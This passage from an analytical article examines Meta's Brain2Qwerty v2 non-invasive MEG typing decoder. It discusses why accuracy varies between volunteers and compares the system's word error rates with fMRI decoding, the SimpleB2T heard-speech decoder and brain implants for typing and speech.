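One volunteer typed "el beneficio supera los riesgos" as "ek benefucui syoera kis ruesgis", and v1 still decoded the intended sentence perfectly. Lévy and colleagues credit the language model. But all ten mistakes are one key to the left of the correct one, as they would be if the right hand had been resting in the wrong place. The fingers may have made their usual movements from the wrong starting point, and the brain signals would then have looked nearly normal. Such mistakes should reduce decoding accuracy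 much less than errors in the finger movements themselves.

Typing mistakes were also too rare to explain much of the difference between people. If a share m of a volunteer's key presses are mistakes, the two error rates combine to give

character error rate = 38 + 27 × m

Brain2Qwerty v2 would have an error rate of 38 percent for a volunteer who made no typing mistakes, and about 43 percent for one who mistyped a fifth of the characters, the most the screening test allowed. That difference of about 5 points is much smaller than the 26 points between the best and worst MEG volunteers in the preprint. The average volunteer mistyped about 4 percent of characters, and the preprint's error margin implies a standard deviation of three or four percentage points. Variation of that size would change the decoder's error rate for a typical person by about one point.

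The formula covers only the direct effect of mistakes. People who make many mistakes may also type less consistently, which could make even their correct key presses harder to decode.

### Whether better typists are easier to decode

Lévy and colleagues don't report whether v2 made fewer errors for volunteers who typed faster or more accurately, and neither does Meta's announcement. There is reason to expect an effect, because a touch typist uses the same finger for a key every time, so each letter corresponds to one movement. Someone who taught themselves to type may reach for "b" with either hand, and the decoder then has to learn two patterns for it from the same number of examples.

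Typing speed could affect accuracy in either direction, because fast typists tend to be practised and consistent, but their key presses overlap more. The v1 volunteers typed about 400 characters a minute, since their sentences averaged 38 characters and took 5.7 seconds to type. The preprint's lower average of 152 characters a minute matches the entire recording, including time spent reading and waiting (193,000 characters in 21.5 hours is 150 a minute).

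At 400 characters a minute, a key press comes every 0.15 seconds. Neighbouring half-second windows then share about 70 percent of their signal, compared with a fifth at 152 characters a minute, and each window contains activity from several movements. Dolan describes an earlier EEG study, led by v1 co-author Svetlana Pinet, in which the motor regions for the left and right hands became active and were suppressed in turn as people typed. In a fast typist, the signal for one hand may not have faded before the other hand's begins. This overlap is compatible with the finding in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* that timing explains little of v1's accuracy, because that experiment used the real key-press times.

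Planning adds to the overlap. According to Dolan, the companion study found that the brain prepares words, syllables and letters before the fingers press the keys. A typist who plans further ahead might give the decoder an early clue to the next letter or make the current one harder to identify.

The v1 volunteers are a poor group for testing the effect of typing skill because the researchers chose them for that skill. Their average time per sentence had a standard deviation of about a second, or 15 to 20 percent of the mean. Typing skill could greatly affect accuracy in the general population and still have little visible effect among people who all type well.

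### Heads, sensors and noise

Jayalath, Landau and colleagues write in *The Brain's Bitter Lesson* that differences in anatomy, task design and scanning hardware make it difficult to combine brain recordings from different people. The v2 volunteers all did the same task in an MEG scanner, so task design and hardware are less likely to explain why accuracy varied between them. Anatomy could still explain it, as could how a person sits in the scanner and how much noise their body produces.

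A conventional MEG helmet is rigid, so it leaves a larger gap around a small head than around a large one. The magnetic field of a small patch of active cortex weakens roughly with the square of the distance. If the motor cortex is four centimetres from the nearest sensor in one person and five in another, the second person's signal is (4/5)² = 0.64 times as strong. Two-thirds of the v1 scanner's sensors measure how the field changes between nearby points, and that difference weakens roughly with the cube of the distance, so the extra centimetre roughly halves their signal.

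*From Thought to Action* reports that, for v1, the researchers measured head position at the start of each session. They could therefore estimate each person's distance from the sensors and compare it with their error rate, but the preprint doesn't include this comparison. One measurement per session also can't show later movement. If a volunteer slowly sinks in the chair, their motor cortex moves away from the sensors, and the pattern that the decoder learned shifts to different sensors.

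The folds of the brain also affect signal strength. MEG mainly detects currents that run parallel to the skull. The measurable part of a current is proportional to sin θ, where θ is the angle between the current and the direction straight out towards the skull, so a current at 30 degrees gives half the signal it would give at 90 degrees. Much of the hand area lies in the wall of a deep groove, where currents run in a direction that MEG detects well, but the groove's shape varies between people. Two volunteers with equally active motor cortices could therefore produce signals of different strength.

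Structural MRI scans would show the folds. The Basque Center has these scans, as well as videos of head position, but left both out of the public release to protect the volunteers' privacy. Outside researchers therefore can't test this explanation with the v1 data, although the original researchers could.

Noise also varies between people. Dental metal, muscle tension, eye movements and heartbeats produce magnetic fields. The v1 researchers excluded one volunteer because of metal, a problem that may affect others more mildly. A person with half the signal-to-noise ratio needs four times as many repeated key presses to get an equally clean average, because random noise in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of presses.

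More training data can partly make up for noise, since the model can learn what a key press looks like from many noisy examples. But when someone uses the system, each key press occurs only once. If noise hides the difference between "v" and "b" in that half-second of recording, the model can't recover it from the signal, however much data it trained on. This would explain why a large dataset could improve everyone's results and still leave wide differences between people.

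A person's signals also change from day to day with their posture, their tiredness and the noise in the room. The joint implant decoder needs a separate adjustment for each day even though the electrodes stay in place. The changes could well be larger in MEG, because the head is in a new position at every visit. A volunteer who sits in nearly the same position each time might be easier to decode than one with a stronger but less stable signal.

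### How common such differences are

Large differences between people are normal in brain decoding. *Teaching neural decoders with language* (2026) reports results for motor imagery, in which people imagine moving a part of the body and a decoder identifies the movement from EEG. The decoders also had to work despite changes between recording sessions. The table shows average accuracy and its standard deviation across people for two ways of adapting the same network.

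| | Three possible movements | Two possible movements |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier added to the network | 50% ± 10 | 67% ± 11 |
| Whole network retrained | 55% ± 13 | 75% ± 11 |

Retraining the whole network raised the average accuracies by five and eight points but didn't reduce the differences between people. In the two-movement task, where guessing gives 50 percent, an average of 75 percent and a standard deviation of 11 points would put about two-thirds of people between 64 and 86 percent. The v2 volunteers' word error rates seem to vary by a similar number of points, though the tasks and units are too different for a direct comparison.

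Finding the cause of these differences takes many more people than measuring them, because in a small group chance alone can produce a strong correlation between, say, error rate and the distance from the head to the sensors. The next table gives the smallest correlation that would be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, and the share of the differences between people that it would explain.

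| Number of people | Smallest significant correlation | Share of differences explained |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (v2) | 0.67 | 44% |
| 19 (v1 with MEG) | 0.46 | 21% |
| 32 | 0.35 | 12% |
| 723 | 0.07 | 0.5% |

With nine volunteers, a factor would have to explain nearly half of the differences in accuracy before the researchers could distinguish its effect from chance. Testing several factors makes a false positive more likely. Even if five independent factors had no effect, there would be a 23 percent chance that at least one looked significant.

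The last two rows correspond to existing studies of people listening or reading. *LibriBrain100* (2026) tested word decoding on 32 people using the same two chapters of a Sherlock Holmes novel, so differences in the text can't explain differences between listeners. *Decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings across 723 participants* (2024) has far more participants, enough to detect even small effects. But they differed in recording method (EEG or MEG), task (reading or listening) and language (Dutch, English or French). To isolate the effect of head size or movement, a researcher would have to compare people who did the same task in the same scanner, which would leave much smaller groups.

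## Comparison with other non-invasive methods and with implants

In its announcement, Meta compares v2's 61 percent word accuracy with 8 percent for other non-invasive methods, and says v2 is approaching the accuracy of systems that require surgery. Participants in the other studies did different tasks, so the differences in accuracy are not due only to the quality of the decoders.

### Where the 8 percent comes from

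Meta gives no source for the 8 percent figure. It probably comes from an earlier study that The Decoder mentions for comparison, in which a functional MRI decoder got 92 to 94 percent of words wrong. The description fits a 2023 *Nature Neuroscience* study by Tang and colleagues, in which people listened to stories in the scanner.

d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, explain that Tang's group used the scans to guide a language model as it generated text. Because functional MRI is slow, every word heard over several seconds affects each image. At 150 words a minute, a six-second window contains 15 words. A decoder can work out roughly what such a passage is about, but it has little chance of recovering each word in order.

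Tang's group tried to decode the meaning of the stories, which word error rate (WER) doesn't measure. If the target is "the child was asleep" and the decoder produces "my son had gone to bed", the meaning is nearly the same, but no word matches and the WER is 150 percent.

The comparison therefore shows that v2 is far better at recovering exact words than a system designed for a different goal. It doesn't show that v2 recovers more meaning, or that its AI methods explain the difference. v2 decodes finger movements, while Tang's decoder used the brain's response to speech, and the scanners also differed. For similar reasons, Yang and colleagues advise against pooling scores from different tasks.

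Still, 8 percent is a reasonable indication of how poorly non-invasive systems transcribed heard speech. In 2025, *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (Jayalath, Landau and Parker Jones) reported that earlier systems of this kind had yet to beat chance on standard measures. The paper's own system was the first to do so clearly. Its BLEU score, which counts short word sequences shared by the output and the target, was 1.4 to 2.6 times that of earlier work.

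v1 is a closer comparison for v2 because it was also non-invasive and decoded typing. Its estimated word accuracy was between 35 and 52 percent, so v2's gain over it is 9 to 26 percentage points, rather than 53.

### Decoding heard words

In September 2026, Oxford researchers reported a much better result for heard speech in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*. They had found that an earlier word decoder relied mostly on the timing of words, so they built a simpler one, SimpleB2T, that processes the recording of each word separately. Its word error rate was 65.6 percent with one recording of each word and 36.6 percent with five.

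For each word, a small neural network turns three seconds of MEG into an embedding and compares it with the embeddings of 92 candidate words. If there are several recordings of the same word, SimpleB2T averages their embeddings, which reduces the noise. It then searches for the sentence with the highest combined score:

score = sum of the brain scores of its words + λ × log P(sentence | prompt)

The probability comes from an LLM, Qwen3-8B, and λ sets its weight. The researchers tested SimpleB2T on 200 sentences that a patient might need, half of them short requests for care (the "core" set) and half more varied. The table gives the word error rates.

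| | Core sentences | More varied sentences | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM without brain data | 73.8% | 91.8% | 83.4% |
| One recording per word | 65.6% | 76.3% | 71.3% |
| Five recordings per word | 36.6% | 44.8% | 41.0% |

The 36.6 percent applies only to the easier half of the sentences, and is slightly better than v2's average of 39 percent. The rate for all 200 sentences is 41 percent, which also requires five recordings of every word. v2 would presumably improve with five attempts at each sentence too. Because it decodes a sentence that someone types once, the fairer comparison is with SimpleB2T's 65.6 or 71.3 percent.

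SimpleB2T was also limited to 92 words, while v2 can spell any word. The small vocabulary makes the LLM more useful, especially if the prompt indicates what kind of sentence to expect. The error rate on the core sentences was 55.2 percent with a generic prompt and 36.6 percent with one describing the patient's situation.

Unlike Brain2Qwerty v2, SimpleB2T also received the start time of each word and the number of words in the sentence.

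All of SimpleB2T's recordings came from one person, so its results cannot show how accuracy varies between people. That person listened to about 80 hours of speech in the scanner, eight times as long as each v2 volunteer spent there. The listener never heard most of the test sentences whole. The researchers assembled them from recordings of their words in other contexts, which is quite different from decoding continuous speech.

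The Oxford test was otherwise strict. The researchers tested SimpleB2T on recordings from sessions they had kept out of training. They also checked that it was using the right brain responses. When they shuffled the responses between words, the error rate on the core sentences rose from 36.6 to 88.3 percent, and with random noise it was 97.1 percent. Both error rates are higher than the LLM's alone, presumably because SimpleB2T gave weight to misleading evidence.

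Without brain data, the LLM also had a word accuracy of 8 percent on the more varied sentences, although it knew the number of words and had only 92 to choose from. A word accuracy that low is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that a decoder is using the brain signal.

*The 2026 PNPL Competition*, a paper whose authors include the SimpleB2T researchers, describes a measure for comparing systems with different vocabularies. It is called open-vocabulary mutual information:

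OVMI = C × I

The score is C × I, where C is the share of everyday word use that the vocabulary covers and I is the average information, in bits, that the decoder's output gives about a word in that vocabulary. If 92 words covered half of everyday use and the output gave four bits about each, the score would be two bits per word. A decoder that can spell anything has a C close to 1, so it could score higher than one with a small vocabulary even if it made more errors. This score would be a better basis than the WER for comparing v2 with SimpleB2T, but it wouldn't remove the differences in task and timing.

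### Paralysed people typing with an implant

The implant study most similar to v2 also decodes typing. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*, Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested two people who could not use their hands. One had a spinal cord injury and could still speak. The other had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a progressive disease of the nerves that control movement, and could not speak.

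The participants looked at a picture of a keyboard and tried to move their fingers. According to Mass General Brigham's *Brain Computer Interface Enables Rapid Communication for Two People with Paralysis*, each letter corresponded to moving one finger up, down or into a curl. With ten fingers, this gives 30 combinations, enough for the alphabet and a few other symbols. A neural network estimated the intended character every 20 milliseconds, and an n-gram model turned the estimates into text while the person was still typing.

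The participant with the spinal injury reached 110 characters, or 22 words, a minute with a WER of 1.6 percent. That is about one wrong word in 62, compared with two in five for v2's average volunteer. According to Nature Asia, the other participant reached up to 47 characters a minute, which is about nine words.

The study's abstract gives an error rate only for the faster participant, so the 1.6 percent, like v2's 22 percent, is the best performer's result. V2's best word error rate is about 14 times the implant's. It is easy to compare v2's average with the implant's best result by mistake, which gives a factor of 24.

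Both studies mostly measured accuracy while people typed sentences that the researchers had chosen. The dataset that Jude and colleagues released contains more than 1,000 sentences that the faster participant copied and only 16 that he composed himself. Composing a sentence while typing it might be harder than copying one, but the 1.6 percent and 39 percent figures don't measure that difference.

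The implant's main advantage is its position. Its electrodes reach 1.5 millimetres into the cortex and record the firing of nearby neurons, whereas an MEG sensor measures the combined magnetic field of many thousands of neurons from a few centimetres away. Two finger movements that involve different neurons in the same small patch of cortex can therefore produce almost identical MEG signals.

The implant also needed much less training data. Jude and colleagues report accurate decoding after as few as 30 calibration sentences, compared with about 2,400 sentences from each v2 volunteer. The 30 sentences don't include some of the preparation, such as the hundreds of trials in the dataset in which participants moved one finger at a time. The system also needs recalibrating. In Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, Daniel Rubin, a co-author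 of the study, compares it to a musical instrument that has to be tuned every day.

Results can differ widely between participants even when the electrodes are inside the brain. Two people with paralysis who typed using brain implants each had 384 electrodes. The faster typist had all of them in the part of the motor cortex that the researchers used for hand movements, on both sides of the brain. The slower typist had only 128 there, all on the left side, which mainly controls the right hand. Smithsonian Magazine's *An experimental brain implant allows people with paralysis to type their thoughts* adds that their different medical conditions may also matter. With only two participants, the researchers can't separate the effects of electrode placement and medical condition.

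### Accuracy "previously exclusive" to surgery

Meta says v2 is approaching levels of accuracy "previously exclusive to techniques that require brain surgery". Zhang and colleagues make a similar claim in their abstract. Whether the claim is fair depends on which implants v2 is compared with.

In 2021, Moses and colleagues decoded the attempted speech of a paralysed man with a median WER of 25.6 percent, according to the SimpleB2T paper. The vocabulary was limited to 50 words and the test set to 50 sentences. A later speech implant from the same research group was much faster, at 78 words a minute, but Scientific American reports that its median WER was still 25 percent.

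v2's best volunteer, at 22 percent, did slightly better than both, and without a 50-word limit. The average volunteer did clearly worse. The comparison also flatters v2 in two ways. Its volunteers were healthy people making real movements, and Moses and colleagues reported the result of their only participant, not the best of nine.

Implants for typing and writing were already more accurate than Brain2Qwerty v2. The review *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation* describes a system that decoded a paralysed man's attempts at handwriting at 90 characters a minute, with 94 percent accuracy, or over 99 percent with autocorrection. If that accuracy was measured per character, the system got about 6 percent of characters wrong without autocorrection, while v2 gets 31 percent wrong even with its language model.

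*The 2026 PNPL Competition* gives a word error rate of 2.5 percent for a 2024 speech implant, compared with roughly 5 to 10 percent for people transcribing ordinary recorded speech. It also notes that the vocabularies of speech implants have grown from 50 words to more than 125,000. The Next Web reports that one implant has allowed a man with ALS to work full time.

Meta's phrase is therefore defensible for v2's best volunteer and the early speech implants, but it would mislead anyone who took it to mean the implants of 2026. Meta's announcement says that data alone could narrow the remaining gap further, while the abstract more cautiously says that more data could "partially" bridge it. Both claims rest on a curve from healthy typists, and more recordings from them might not bring the same improvement for patients.

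### People who cannot move their fingers

Paralysed people have used implants, which is a more basic advantage than accuracy. *The 2026 PNPL Competition*, from an Oxford-led group, objects on this basis that there is no clear path from decoding typing to helping people who can't move their fingers. Such people can't type the thousands of sentences that v2 needed for training.

The typing implant provides the best evidence that people can lose movement without losing the brain signals for it. Its two participants could not type, but when they tried to move their fingers, their motor cortex still produced signals that a decoder could tell apart. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex*, a follow-up study of the faster participant, found that his brain activity patterns became more compact as his typing improved, which suggests that these signals can also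 change with practice.

v2's design makes the reply stronger than it would have been for v1. Because v2 needs no key-press times, researchers could ask a paralysed person to attempt a given sentence and train the encoder on the recording.

But the implant results don't show that MEG would pick up enough of the signal. Electrodes in the cortex can distinguish attempted movements that sensors outside the head might not. Attempted typing also lacks some of the brain activity of real typing. When a healthy finger hits a key, the brain receives feedback about touch and movement, and v1's window for each key press included the 0.3 seconds afterwards. If Brain2Qwerty partly relies on the response to that feedback, its accuracy would fall for people who don't receive it. Recording attempted typing with MEG in even a few paralysed people would help to show whether the signal is sufficient.

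The cause of the paralysis also matters. Meta says in the announcement that the research could help millions of people whose brain lesions prevent them from communicating. The implant participants had a spinal injury and ALS, but a lesion that destroyed the hand area of the motor cortex could remove the signals that v2 decodes. ScienceBlog notes that some people can't form even an imagined finger movement, so a typing implant wouldn't work for them.

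According to The Next Web, Meta accepts that fully locked-in people probably wouldn't benefit unless researchers redesigned the task around imagined movements. Meta's statement may date from v1, but it still applies because v2's volunteers also physically typed. The implant study tested attempted movements, which are different from imagined ones.

The Oxford group's approach has a similar gap. SimpleB2T decodes words that a person hears, but a patient wants to express words that nobody has said yet. The researchers use heard speech because it produces stronger responses with known timing, and they say that SimpleB2T is not yet a practical interface. To help patients, they would have to move from heard to imagined speech, and the Brain2Qwerty researchers would have to move from real to attempted movement. Decoding attempted movement has worked with implants in people who could no longer type,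 so the claim that typing has "no clear path" seems too strong for typing in general, though it is fair for typing with MEG.

Training time would remain an obstacle. The PNPL organisers argue that a practical system must adapt to a new user from minutes of recordings. Their contest tests this with about 40, 20 or 10 minutes per person, and with none for eight people. v2's volunteers each gave ten hours, which many people with severe paralysis couldn't do, particularly in a scanner that requires them to keep their heads still.

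### Wearable sensors

The portable MEG systems that the v2 researchers hope to use with patients usually rely on optically pumped magnetometers, or OPMs. An OPM shines a laser through a small glass cell of metal vapour, and a magnetic field changes how much of the light gets through.

Wittevrongel, Holmes and colleagues built a working real-time brain-computer interface with these sensors five years before v2 (*Practical real-time MEG-based neural interfacing with optically pumped magnetometers*, 2021). Their result makes wearable hardware a realistic prospect, but it doesn't show that the sensors would match v2's accuracy on typed sentences.

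A wearable helmet also wouldn't immediately make the system usable at home, because OPMs still need protection from outside magnetic fields. A ventilator or powered wheelchair next to the patient would add more interference. The two people with typing implants, by contrast, used them where they lived.

### The conditions side by side

"None" under timing means that the decoder did not receive the times of individual words or key presses.

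| System | Task | Participants | Vocabulary | Timing information | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain2Qwerty v2 (MEG, 2026) | Typing sentences | 9 healthy people | Open | None | 39% average, 22% best |
| Tang and colleagues (functional MRI, 2023) | Listening to stories | Healthy people | Open | None | 92–94% |
| SimpleB2T, one recording per word (MEG, 2026) | Listening to speech | 1 healthy person | 92 words | Start of each word, number of words | 65.6% core, 71.3% all |
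| SimpleB2T, five recordings per word (MEG, 2026) | Listening to speech | 1 healthy person | 92 words | Start of each word, number of words | 36.6% core, 41.0% all |
| Moses and colleagues (implant, 2021) | Attempting to speak | 1 paralysed person | 50 words | Word times detected from the brain signal | 25.6% median |
| Speech implant (2024) | Attempting to speak | 1 paralysed person | Over 125,000 words | None | 2.5% |
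| Typing implant (2026) | Attempting finger movements | 2 paralysed people | Open | None | 1.6% for the faster typist |
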